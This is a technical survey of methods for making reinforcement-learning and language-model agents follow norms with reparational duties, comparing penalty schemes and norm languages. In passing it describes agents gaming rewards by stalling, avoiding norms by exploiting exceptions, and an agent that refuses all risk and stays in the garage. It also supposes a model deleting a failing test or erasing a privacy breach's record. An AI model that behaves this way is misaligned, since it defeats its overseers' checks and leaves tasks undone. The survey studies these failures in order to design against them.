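The first version of this work, from 2021, had no penalties. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes it as a "normative supervisor" that watched an already trained agent. At each step, the supervisor translated the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, ran a theorem prover and removed every forbidden action from the agent's options. If no action was left, it allowed those that conflicted with the fewest rules.

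Using a supervisor handled secondary duties well, but the agent learned nothing about the norms and could not plan around them. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road. By the time the supervisor intervenes, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

In 2022, Neufeld therefore ran the prover during training too, and subtracted a fixed penalty for every forbidden action. The agent could rank avoiding penalties above everything else, so the size of the penalty made no difference. The test was a tiny Pac-Man game with a single ghost that the agent must not eat:

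| When the norm applied | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.851 | 68.5% |
| during play only | 0 | 46.6% |
| during training only | 0.142 | 82.0% |
| during both | 0.001 | 86.3% |

But the fixed penalty mishandled secondary duties. For example, an agent may have a duty to do *a* and, failing that, *b*, in a state where it can only do *b* or *c*. The agent can do only one thing at a time, so the duty to do *a* forbids both *b* and *c*. The one-thing-at-a-time rule has no exceptions, so it defeats the duty to do *b*. Both actions then carry the same penalty, and the agent picks whichever is more profitable.

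The 2024 paper shows this with the pacifist merchant. Even with a better definition of violation, the merchant fought the bandits instead of handing over its goods. It could not avoid the area where they were, and being there already broke a norm, so handing over the goods would not have reduced the penalty.

Neufeld's remedy is to count violations. The agent now narrows down its options in three steps:

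1. It keeps the actions that lead to the fewest non-compliant steps over the whole journey, with later steps discounted.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest rules right now.
3. Among these, it takes the most profitable.

With this change, the merchant unloaded. On another map, it could choose to enter a second dangerous area, or avoid it and then have to cross two more. It entered the second area because one deliberate violation prevented two later ones.

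The order of the steps still leaves a problem, because Step 1 counts a time step that breaks ten rules the same as one that breaks a single rule. Suppose the hospital robot has left its cart and can either return immediately without alerting staff, or alert them first and return one time step later. Returning silently involves one non-compliant time step and alerting staff involves two, so the robot returns silently regardless of how many rules each option breaks.

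Running a theorem prover at every training step is also slow. Neufeld computed the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions, which reduced training time by about 99.5%. The method still could not represent duties with deadlines.

### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

Temporal logic can express deadlines, and Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues combined it with reinforcement learning in 2019. Their "restraining bolt", named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient, is a list of formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces, each with a reward for satisfying it.

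A program turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace one state at a time and is in an accepting state whenever the formula is true of the trace so far. The agent's state includes the state of every automaton, so its policy can depend on whether it violated a norm earlier.

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues showed that rewarding an agent for satisfying a formula that describes compliance goes wrong for conditional norms. "If you are at a tree, do not cut wood" is true at every step when the merchant is not at a tree, so the merchant collects a reward for doing nothing.

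They worked through a small map with a dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells at the market. Cutting wood is forbidden, and each compliant step earns a reward of r. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and has three main options:

- It can fight its way out, mine the ore, leave the tree alone and sell the ore.
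- It can do the same but also cut the wood and sell it.
- It can stay and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collecting r each time, until the injuries end the game and cost it 50 points.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option beats the second only if r is above 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. It beats the third only if r is below about 60.0. No value of r satisfies both conditions, and agents in the experiments did get stuck in cycles.

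The figure of 103 assumes that the merchant loses one step's reward by cutting the wood. If the formula begins with "always", a violation makes it false for good, and the merchant loses the reward for the rest of the trip. The lower limit then falls to about 22. If r is above about 21.6, however, the merchant earns more by wasting a few steps on failed escapes and then completing the trip lawfully than by leaving at once, so there is still no suitable value of r.

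### Violation, automaton, penalty

Neufeld and colleagues therefore designed the *normative* restraining bolt, which penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance. It describes each norm by a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and subtracts a penalty at that moment. Compliance earns nothing, so the agent has no reward to collect by stalling.

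Each temporal type of duty has its own pattern. For the hospital robot, with F for "eventually" and U for "until", they give:

| Duty | Violation specification | When it becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| alert staff (punctual) | F(unattended ∧ ¬alert) | The cart is unattended and there is no alert. |
| stay (maintenance) | F(start ∧ (¬end U unattended)) | The shift has started, and the cart is unattended before it is over. |
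| report (achievement) | F(unattended ∧ ¬alert ∧ (¬report U end)) | After a missing alert, the shift ends before there is a report. |

The duty to stay and the alert have separate formulas and separate penalties. If they were joined with "and", the primary duty would absorb the secondary one. A robot that has left its cart has incurred the first penalty but can still avoid the second.

A formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true, so its automaton would remain in the accepting state for the rest of the run. The agent would then pay at every later step whatever it did, and would have no reason to avoid a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by resetting the automaton:

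- After violating a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state and waits for the trigger to occur again.
- After violating a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before, so the next step away from the cart is another violation.

The robot receives a penalty for every time step it spends away, so the designer has to consider the length of a time step when choosing the penalty.

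Exceptions are handled by refunding the penalty. In one experiment, cutting wood cost the merchant 100 points, but it was permitted to cut some if it had none, and a second formula returned the 100 points in that case. The merchant cut wood once. The refund cancels the penalty but leaves the norm in force, and it does not affect secondary duties. For example, if a nurse sends the robot away, a refund can cancel the penalty for leaving, but F(unattended ∧ ¬alert) still becomes true if the robot raises no alert, so the alert rule needs its own refund.

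### When a penalty becomes a price

For the pacifist merchant, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload during an attack there. They also forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, because otherwise it could have stayed near home. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second, although the route through it offered more resources.

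It may seem odd that the primary duty needs a penalty of only 5. To see why, let g be what the agent gains by breaking the primary duty, c the cost of the repair, and p₁ and p₂ the penalties for violating the primary and secondary duties. If full compliance counts as 0, the alternatives are worth:

- violating and repairing: g − p₁ − c
- violating without repairing: g − p₁ − p₂

The agent repairs a violation only if the second penalty, p₂, is greater than c. If it is, the agent avoids deliberate violations only if the first penalty, p₁, is greater than g − c. The merchant has to give up its goods to repair a violation, so c is large, and most of the deterrence comes from that loss.

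The deterrent fails when the merchant has little to lose. Suppose it comes to a fork where one route is safe and the other leads through bandits to one extra resource. Assume the rewards from the small map, no discounting and no extra punishment for unloading away from the market. The extra resource is then worth 150 points. With penalties of 5 and 120, the routes compare as follows:

| Goods carried | Safe route | Enter and unload | Enter and fight | Best choice |
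|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 145 | 25 | enter and unload |
| one | 0 | 45 | 25 | enter and unload |
| two | 0 | −55 | 25 | enter and fight |

The merchant never takes the safe route. With one item or none, it deliberately breaks the primary duty and carries out the repair, because the penalty and the surrendered goods add up to less than the resource's value. With two items, it would lose 200 by surrendering the goods, so it fights and takes the 120 penalty instead. Raising the second penalty to 1,000 would keep a merchant with two items on the safe route but would not change the other rows. The first penalty has to exceed 150 to stop deliberate violations in all three.

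In such cases the agent has no separate concept of wrongdoing, so a 5-point penalty for a violation has the same effect on its policy as a 5-point charge for a permitted action. Some researchers accept this. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe an agent that plans relief work after an earthquake. The agent earns 18 points for organising a camp for survivors and loses 5 for building a shelter too soon after a tremor. If waiting would make the camp impossible, the agent builds early and gains 13 points overall. Shams and colleagues regard such violations as justified because the plan has the highest total value.

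That is reasonable if the 5 points accurately measure the danger of building early. A library, too, may be content to let borrowers return books late as long as they pay the fine. The medicine cart is different, because the hospital doesn't want the robot to leave whenever a delivery is valuable enough, and it can't know in advance how valuable deliveries will be. The hospital could make the first penalty larger than any possible gain, but the agent may then refuse to take any risk.

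A violation specification still differs from a toll because its automaton registers every violation. The hospital can therefore see that a robot regularly leaves despite the penalty, and can raise the penalty. It could also write a specification with a much higher penalty for, say, a third violation in one shift, much as courts treat repeat offenders more severely.

Delay weakens the deterrent further. If the penalty for a missing report is 100 and the shift ends 50 steps after the robot decides whether to raise the alert, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the penalty to about 0.5 at the time of that decision. The robot may still file the report near the deadline, when the discounted penalty is large, but the prospect of having to write one will hardly stop it from skipping the alert.

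An agent can also exploit the norms without incurring a penalty. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend. One test setting is whether the agent or something outside it makes a norm inapplicable. A merchant could exploit the permission to cut wood by throwing away its wood to qualify for the exception, then cutting more.

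### Calculating the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues found the values 5 and 120 by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced this with a calculation. "MORL" is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for each goal. Here, each norm is a goal of its own, with a reward of −1 for each violation. The designer ranks the norms, and the program works out the penalties:

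1. It computes every policy that would be best for some choice of penalties.
2. It selects the policy that minimises violations of the top-ranked norm, then of the second, and so on, and considers the agent's own task last.
3. It finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

For the pacifist merchant, the calculation gave penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload. These are a little over half of the hand-picked values, and the merchant behaved the same way. The price problem does not arise on this map, because the penalties are just large enough to make every deliberate violation unprofitable. The result depends on the map and its rewards, so somebody would have to repeat the calculation if, for example, the price of ore doubled.

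Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind exists for any strict ranking of the norms, and that an agent trained with the calculated penalties will find one if it learns optimally. Without a ranking, a policy can minimise violations of every norm at once if each state has an action that is best for all the norms.

The guarantee applies to discounted violations. At a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for slightly less than one violation now. A policy that minimizes discounted violations may therefore postpone violations and commit more of them in total.

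The ranking matters when norms conflict. In another test, the merchant's top priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. With only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the one dangerous area it had to and avoided the other. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm had the larger penalty. The size of a penalty depends on how tempting the violation is as well as how much the norm matters.

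Separate estimates also allow the norms to be changed without restarting training. When a permission to cut wood came into force after 15 steps, the merchant passed the first tree and cut wood from the second.

Calculating the two penalties for the sunset example took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the map was small. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

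### Pac-Man with conflicting norms

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler moved to a game too large for this calculation. Their Pac-Man maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Eating a power pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. They replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, whose input combines features of the game with the current state of each automaton. They used two standard training methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

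The agents had to follow one of six sets of norms:

| Norm set | Rules |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghosts. |
| Vegetarian | Eat no ghosts, but the blue one is permitted. |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. |
| HungryVegan | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and eat no ghosts. |
| HungryVegetarian | The same, but the blue ghost is permitted. |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | The same as HungryVegan, and give up a turn after eating a ghost. |

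HungryVegan is a real dilemma, which the designers settled by giving priority to the duty to eat a ghost. The last set adds a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Neufeld and colleagues could not calculate the penalties, so they searched for them. For each norm set, a program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each combination and ran every agent through 1,000 games. It then rated the results by game score and by compliance with each norm, with a norm counting ten times as much as one ranked just below it. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains every agent for that long requires around 2,500 core-hours.

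With the best penalties, they trained 20 new agents per set and had each play 10,000 games. These are the averages per game:

| Agent | Missed the duty to eat a ghost | Ghosts eaten despite the ban | Failed to give up a turn | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 0.727 | 3.644 | 3.388 | 85% |
| PPO, Vegan | – | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| DQN, HungryVegan | 0.406 | 0.093 | – | 18% |
| PPO, HungryVegan | 0.036 | 1.032 | – | 82% |
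| DQN, HungryPenaltyVegan | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0 | 77% |
| PPO, HungryPenaltyVegan | 0.033 | 1.099 | 0.003 | 90% |

In the PPO version of the last set, Pac-Man broke the primary duty, the ban on eating ghosts, about 1.1 times a game. This is close to the one violation that the norms require, since it has to eat one ghost. It failed to give up a turn afterwards 0.0032 times a game, or after roughly three in every thousand ghosts eaten, whereas agents trained without norms failed to do so after more than nine in ten. The agent had therefore learned the secondary duty of giving up a turn almost perfectly.

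The duty to give up a turn was easy to learn, though. It lowered the score by one point and added some risk from the other ghost, in a game where these agents averaged over 1,000 points. The merchant had to surrender its goods, which is a much harder test of whether a penalty can make an agent give up something valuable to repair a violation. Giving up a turn also does nothing for the ghost, so it is more like a small punishment than a remedy.

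The duty was also easier to learn because the agent received a list of features. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents on images of the game instead, the agents learned the simple ban and the duty to eat a ghost separately, but training failed for the sets of norms in which the two conflict, including the one with the secondary duty. The researchers attributed this to the delay before some penalties. The agent is penalized as soon as it eats a forbidden ghost, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, and the agent has trouble connecting it to what it did earlier. Many reparational obligations also have a deadline well after the violation.

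Even the agents that learned from images received correct information about when they had eaten a ghost. A robot with cameras would have to recognise violations itself, and its mistakes would lead to undeserved or missed penalties.

### The car that stays in the garage

The 2026 search does not use the previous year's strict ranking, which Neufeld and colleagues consider unworkable where every useful action carries some risk. If a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions, the best policy under a strict ranking is to stay in the garage. Any trip involves a small chance of a collision, and even a tiny increase in that chance outweighs every lower-ranked norm and the passenger's wish to get somewhere. The merchant that circled near its home was an early example of this problem.

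The factor of ten in their rating is a compromise, so a large improvement in a lower-ranked norm can make up for a slight decline in a higher-ranked one. In the HungryVegetarian set, increasing the factor only marginally improved compliance with the top-ranked duty to eat a ghost, while the agent ate many more forbidden ghosts.

A strict ranking has a further drawback for secondary duties. Suppose the duty to stay with the cart strictly outranks the duty to raise an alert. A robot that has left the cart will then always skip the alert if doing so lets it return a moment sooner, however serious the danger to patients. Finite penalties let the hospital decide how many extra seconds the robot may stay away to raise an alert. But other rewards can then outweigh the penalty for leaving the cart, so the designer has to choose between an agent that may commit violations when the reward is large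 enough and one that may fail to do its work.

### Agents built on language models

The merchant and Pac-Man have only a few actions, and a program can tell at each step which facts hold. An agent built on a large language model, which might book travel or issue refunds, has far more ways to go wrong. One approach is to leave the model's training unchanged and check each action before it takes effect, much as the normative supervisor did.

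Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, built such a system. The model can only propose actions. A fixed program compares each proposal with written constraints and the current state, and either adds it to a permanent log or rejects it. In their example, a father has promised to pick up Grandma from her home on his way back from the airport. His flight is late, and a language model produces a new schedule that looks fine but leaves her out. The program rejects the schedule because a commitment in the log cannot silently disappear.

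The system can also store an obligation with a trigger, a deadline and a remedy. When the trigger occurs, the obligation can prompt a proposal for the remedy, and that proposal must pass the same check. This is close to the form of a contrary-to-duty rule. In pilot runs, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and the checking program accepted no invalid ones. It accepted 24 of the 40 proposals made mid-task and rejected the other 16. These runs test the checking program, not how reliably a language model would recognise that it has wronged somebody and make amends on its own initiative.

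Chang and Geng use "compensation" as is common in database engineering, to mean reversing an earlier step. If an agent books the wrong hotel, it cancels the booking, and the current state then leaves out the booking and anything else the cancellation reversed. The program also makes sure nothing still depends on the reversed step, so the agent does not, for example, cancel a reservation that a later delivery relies on.

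Repairing a wrong is different. Suppose the agent has also sent the hotel a guest's medical records. The agent can't undo the disclosure, though the guest may be entitled to a notification and an apology. The duty of confidentiality also continues, and the outcome remains worse than if the agent had never sent the records. An agent that looks only at the current state after a "compensated" step would miss all this, because the state looks much as if the step had never happened.

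In both cases, the system forbids a repair from deleting the evidence that made it necessary unless the program confirms that the problem is solved. Without this rule, the easiest way for a model to fix a failing test would be to delete the test, and the easiest way to deal with a privacy breach would be to erase the record of the email. The log also keeps steps that the agent has since reversed, so an auditor can still find the original violation.

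The guarantees cover only the constraints that somebody has encoded. If nobody has encoded the duty to notify the guest, the program will accept a plan that cancels the hotel booking without notifying the guest.

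## Norm languages that have a place for reparation

A program that checks an agent's conduct can enforce only the norms written down for it. Several languages exist for writing norms, and they differ in how much they can express about what follows a breach. The hospital robot's rules are a good test of these languages because they form a chain of three duties: to stay with the cart, to alert staff at once, and to report before the shift ends.

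### LegalRuleML

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines an XML format for statutes and contracts. OASIS is a consortium that publishes technical standards. In LegalRuleML, a "prescriptive statement" contains the norm, a "penalty statement" contains an ordered list of further duties, and a "reparation statement" connects the penalty to the norm. Each duty in the list applies once the agent has violated all the earlier ones. With the tags shortened, the robot's norms are:

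```
<PrescriptiveStatement key="ps1">
  <if> onShift </if>
  <then> <Obligation> stay </Obligation> </then>
</PrescriptiveStatement>

<PenaltyStatement key="pen1">
  <SuborderList>
    <Obligation> alert </Obligation>
    <Obligation> reportByEndOfShift </Obligation>
  </SuborderList>
</PenaltyStatement>

<ReparationStatement>
  <Reparation>
    <appliesPenalty keyref="#pen1"/>
    <toPrescriptiveStatement keyref="#ps1"/>
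  </Reparation>
</ReparationStatement>
```

The list can have any length. A draft OASIS schema also lets one reparation attach several penalties to several norms, so the hospital could reuse the list for a robot that leaves a drugs cabinet open.

A LegalRuleML document only stores norms. To reason with them, Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, translate them into defeasible rules for the prover SPINdle. Their translation appends the penalty list to the norm, which gives a chain of reparation (OBL marks an obligation):

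ps1: onShift ⇒ OBL stay ⊗ OBL alert ⊗ OBL reportByEndOfShift

Given the facts about a shift, SPINdle can compute which of the three duties apply.

LegalRuleML handles exceptions with override statements, which give one rule priority over another. In Lam and Hashmi's sample contract, special orders carry a surcharge, but premium customers are exempt. They encode the exemption as an obligation not to add the surcharge and let it override the general rule. Using this pattern for the nurse who takes charge of the cart would oblige the robot to leave. A defeater would fit better because it blocks a duty without creating another.

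The translation keeps deadlines only in the names of statements. In the sample contract, a customer who doesn't pay within seven days owes 5% interest, and later another 1.5%. The translated rule contains the statement "payIn7days", and another program has to work out whether seven days have passed. An author can tag a duty in LegalRuleML as an achievement obligation, but the tag does not appear in the translated formula.

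The translation can also give wrong results when the robot's norms are written as separate rules. A LegalRuleML rule can have the violation of another norm as its condition. If the condition refers to an obligation, the translation correctly requires both "OBL stay" and "¬stay". But if it refers to a whole rule, the translation also treats that rule as violated whenever the rule doesn't apply. An off-duty robot would then count as having violated ps1 and would have to alert staff every night.

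Another weakness of references to whole rules is that the test checks only the first duty in a chain, so a robot that leaves and raises the alert gets the same verdict, "violation", as one that leaves and does nothing.

### CL and contract diagrams

Contracts often specify the consequence of a breach in the same clause as the duty. Cristian Prisacariu and Gerardo Schneider designed the language CL the same way, so each obligation or prohibition includes the contract that applies if somebody breaks it. Schneider (2008), in *Specification and Analysis of e-Contracts*, lists such nested clauses among the requirements for a contract language.

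Prisacariu and Schneider describe the first version in *A Formal Language for Electronic Contracts*. It translates contracts into an extension of the µ-calculus, a logic for verifying programs. In *CL*, they later combined deontic logic with a logic of actions and showed that the result is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether a formula holds.

Pace and Schneider, in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts*, discuss the design choices behind languages of this type. They use two operators for breaches:

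- CTD(a, C): do a, and if you don't, contract C applies.
- CTP(a, C): don't do a, and if you do, contract C applies.

With "notEnd" for any action other than the end of the shift, the robot's norms fit on one line:

Any*? . CTP(leave, CTD(alert, O(notEnd* . report)))

The star means "any number of times", the dot means "followed by", and the question mark tests what has happened so far. The formula therefore means that, after any sequence of actions, the robot must not leave the cart. If it leaves, it must alert staff in the next step. If it doesn't alert them, it must file a report before the shift ends.

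Because the norms apply to actions, a robot that leaves once and stays away for an hour commits one violation. In DeoTEL, where duties apply to states, it would commit one in every state while it was away. A second departure starts a new copy of the clause, with its own alert and report.

Pace and Schneider show that even a short formula like this leaves questions open, such as whether a repair can come before the breach. If CTD(a, O(b)) just offers a choice between a and b, the agent can do b immediately. On the usual reading, b counts only after the agent has failed to do a, which distinguishes a reparation from an ordinary choice. But then an alert that the robot sends while it is leaving does not count, and the robot has to send another, even though a hospital would probably prefer the early one.

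It can also be unclear when a breach happens. In Pace and Schneider's example, the law requires people to hand in form A on Monday and form B on Tuesday, unless officials stop them. John spends Monday on the beach, and the police arrest him as Tuesday begins. They argue that he is guilty because he didn't hand in form A. His lawyer replies that the obligation covered both forms, and that officials stopped him from completing it. Pace and Schneider propose that a contract fails as soon as nobody can satisfy it, which dates the breach to Monday. That date determines when the secondary duty of reparation begins.

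Their notation can also express a duty to choose, which DeoTEL cannot. O(alert + callPorter) lets the robot decide which of the two to do. O(alert) + O(callPorter) means that one of the two duties applies and that someone else may decide which. The difference can matter financially. If John is "obliged to sell 100 shares at $1 each or 50 at the market price", he and the buyer would each want to make the choice.

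For exceptions there is an operator "unless", which suspends a contract if another one is fulfilled. The grammar has no place for the person who must act, so an author has to put names into the actions. C-O Diagrams, a related graphical notation, add this. *A CNL for Contract-Oriented Diagrams* describes each clause as a box with an agent, conditions, a time limit and an optional reference to a reparation, as *A CNL for Contract-Oriented Diagrams* (2014) explains. The robot needs three boxes:

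| Box | Agent | Norm | Time limit | Reparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | must not leave the cart | during the shift | box 2 |
| 2 | robot | must alert staff | one time step | box 3 |
| 3 | robot | must file a report | end of the shift | none |

*Conformance Verification of Normative Specifications using C-O Diagrams* (2012) uses timed automata (automata with clocks) to check a program against such a diagram. A program conforms if it complies with every obligation and prohibition or, after a violation, carries out the reparation. A robot that always abandons its cart and always sends an alert would therefore conform. The paper proposes comparing programs by the number or weight of the clauses they violate, but leaves this to later work.

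### ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language, or ODRL, is a web standard for rules about using data, music and other digital content. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* has two properties for breaches. A prohibition can have a "remedy", and a duty can have a "consequence". The robot's first two norms become:

```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "assigner": "hospital",
  "assignee": "robot",
  "prohibition": [{
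    "target": "medicineCart",
    "action": "leaveUnattended",
    "remedy": [{ "action": "alertStaff" }]
  }]
}
```

In a real policy, the names would be web identifiers, and the hospital would have to define the two actions in a profile, which is an extension of the vocabulary.

The third norm does not fit because ODRL forbids a remedy from having a consequence, and a consequence from having another consequence, so a chain can contain only two norms. Listing the report as a second remedy would not help, because the robot would then have to carry out both remedies every time it left. The hospital could write a separate duty to alert staff when the cart is unattended, with the report as its consequence, but a consequence is added to the original duty, so a robot that had filed the report would still have to alert staff.

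W3C illustrates the difference between a remedy and a consequence with contracts about data. Someone who indexes a data set despite a prohibition must anonymise it, and this remedy returns the prohibition to the state "not infringed". Someone who fails to delete a document must still delete it and, as a consequence, also pay €10 to a charity. Only the remedy is therefore compensatory. Because a remedy resets the prohibition, a robot that left and raised the alert ends up in the same state as one that never left.

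Consequences are hard to apply to duties with deadlines. If a company misses a deadline for supplying data, it owes a fine and must still fulfil the original duty, which is impossible because the date has passed. W3C asks developers to provide a way to relax the original duty but does not specify one.

*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by treating a policy as a database query on a log of events. If a deadline is missed, the query ignores the date and checks that the duty was performed late and that the consequence was carried out at or after the deadline. A company that supplies the data two days late and then pays the fine satisfies the policy, but one that only pays the fine violates it.

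For a prohibition with a remedy, the query looks for a forbidden act that no remedy follows. Suppose the log for the robot is:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | the robot leaves the cart |
| 2 | the robot returns |
| 3 | the robot leaves again |
| 4 | the robot alerts staff |

The verdict on the prohibition is "violated" until time 4. The alert then repairs both departures because it follows both. The temporal formula for the Privacy Act has the same weakness. An alert ten hours later would also count as a repair. The conditions compare features of an event with fixed values, so an author who wants to require an alert "within a minute of leaving" would need to add a feature that records the time since the departure.

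This semantics also prohibits everything that no permission covers. If the hospital does not permit the robot to leave, leaving violates the policy by default, and no remedy can change that. For the remedy to have any effect, the hospital has to permit the departure, perhaps through a rule that permits everything. The prohibition then requires only an alert after each departure.

The nurse's order poses another difficulty. ODRL lets a policy's author decide whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence in a conflict, but the setting applies to the whole policy. By default, a conflict makes the entire policy void. Salas and colleagues note that once a general permission is in place, a more specific permission can no longer create an exception to a prohibition. The author has to write the exception into the prohibition's conditions.

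ODRL names the parties explicitly, but researchers disagree about how many of them must perform a duty they share. An earlier semantics by Bonatti and colleagues requires all of them to perform it, whereas Salas and colleagues require only one. If the alert duty applies to all the robots on a ward, the number of alerts required depends on which semantics the checker uses.

W3C's *formal semantics*, a draft on how software should evaluate policies, states that a prohibition may have a remedy for a breach but gives no procedure for evaluating one. Its section on the evaluation report is still unwritten. Akaichi and colleagues built their own framework for obligations with deadlines partly because there was no official formal semantics.

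Salas and colleagues have released code that compares a data provider's policy with a customer's request, and a European project uses it for negotiations in data marketplaces. The code covers permissions, prohibitions and obligations, but not remedies or consequences. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas and Pareti, 2026) continues this work.

### LogiKEy and the duty to erase data

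LogiKEy lets a norm author choose how to represent a breach, whereas LegalRuleML, CL and ODRL each commit the author to one way. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present LogiKEy as a workbench for trying out a legal text with different deontic logics. They want autonomous systems to include a separate reasoner that checks each action the planner proposes against such texts before the system carries it out.

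The workbench runs on proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL, which use higher-order logic, a language that can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. A deontic formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. In standard deontic logic, with R for the relation between a world and its ideal worlds, the definition of "obligatory" is:

O p = λw. ∀v. (R w v → p v)

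This is the usual definition, with the world w as the function's input. To use a different logic, one replaces the definitions and keeps the provers. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018), a single line selects the logic by importing the file with its definitions.

The main test concerns Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It uses four sentences:

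1. Companies must process personal data lawfully.
2. If a company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.
3. If it has processed them lawfully, it must keep them. (This comes from an agreement with the customer, not from the GDPR.)
4. A company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

These have the same structure as Chisholm's sentences about Jones and his neighbours. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded them in standard deontic logic and in system E, which ranks worlds from better to worse:

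| Query | Standard deontic logic | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Are the sentences consistent? | no | yes, the tool finds a model |
| Must the company erase Peter's data? | yes | not reported |
| Must it keep Peter's data? | yes | not reported |
| Is it obligatory to kill Mary? | yes | no, the tool finds a counterexample |

In standard deontic logic, the contradiction implies a duty to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. System E avoids this, but the queries that Benzmüller and colleagues report for it don't include the one a company would care about most, which is whether it must actually erase the data. System E has no factual detachment, so the duty to erase remains conditional even when the data were processed unlawfully. If Peter's data are protected in every world, the best worlds are those where the company processed them lawfully and kept them, so System E yields an unconditional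 duty to keep the data.

The robot's norms follow the same pattern:

```
N1: "⌊○<stay | onShift>⌋"
N2: "⌊○<alert | onShift ∧ ¬stay>⌋"
N3: "⌊○<report | onShift ∧ ¬stay ∧ ¬alert>⌋"
```

The tools can confirm that these norms are consistent and search for unwanted consequences. Like the duty to erase, the duty to alert staff remains conditional, and it may no longer hold if one adds a detail such as the ward where the robot left the cart. LogiKEy also includes the logic of Carmo and Jones, which derives actual duties, but it has unintended consequences of its own.

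LogiKEy's great advantage is its expressiveness. Its GDPR norms begin with "for every data set d", so erasing one person's data does not fulfil the obligation to erase anyone else's. The earlier *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* used a single statement for "data has been processed lawfully", so it could not distinguish one person's data from another's. Temporal formulas for the Privacy Act had the same problem.

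A drawback of higher-order logic is that it is undecidable, so a prover that finds no proof may have run out of time. When Benzmüller and colleagues checked whether the GDPR sentences lead to a contradiction in system E, the provers timed out. A model showed that they do not, since contradictory sentences have no model. Models are harder to find when the logic includes time and agents. A student embedded a temporal stit logic, but that logic requires infinite models and the tools search only for finite ones.

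### A recent account without secondary duties

Some new formalisms still do not represent breaches. One is the formalism in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), which is intended for specifying legal contracts that a computer can execute. In the paper's example, unlocking a door obliges the agent to get it locked again, and the obligation persists until something explicitly ends it.

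Their method works backwards through a series of actions to find out whether an obligation holds at the end. Suppose the agent unlocks the door and then presses the button that opens it. Pressing the button does not affect obligations, so the method removes that step and checks whether the agent had to lock the door just after unlocking it. Unlocking the door creates that obligation.

In this style, starting a shift creates the robot's duty to stay with the cart, which works well. Leaving the cart could create the duty to alert staff, but it would do so even when a nurse had taken over, because the trigger is leaving the cart, whether or not that violates a norm. The duty to report is even harder to express because it arises when the robot has failed to do something, and a failure to act is not an action that could create a duty.

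Kalala and colleagues leave reparational obligations to future work. The situation calculus does not rule them out, since Claßen and Delgrande had already used it for contrary-to-duty rules.

### Comparison of the languages

The CL column refers to Pace and Schneider's notation, with C-O Diagrams where they add something. The LegalRuleML column assumes Lam and Hashmi's translation.

| Feature | LegalRuleML | CL | ODRL 2.2 | LogiKEy with system E | Situation calculus (Kalala and colleagues) |
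|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains longer than two | yes, as an ordered list | yes, by nesting | no | yes, as separate conditional duties | no |
| Deadlines | only as names | as sequences of actions; clocks in C-O Diagrams | fixed dates | no | no, though actions have times |
| Exceptions | override statements and defeaters | "unless" | conditions, or one setting for the whole policy | only as conditions in each norm | actions that end an obligation |
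| Several parties | as arguments of a statement | in the names of actions; a separate field in C-O Diagrams | yes | as arguments of a statement | not distinguished |
| Repeated violations | only if each has its own label | each forbidden act starts a new clause | one remedy can cover several | only if each has its own label | no |
| Available checker | SPINdle | decidable logic; timed automata for C-O Diagrams | database queries; released code omits remedies | Isabelle/HOL's provers and model finders | a method, but no program yet |

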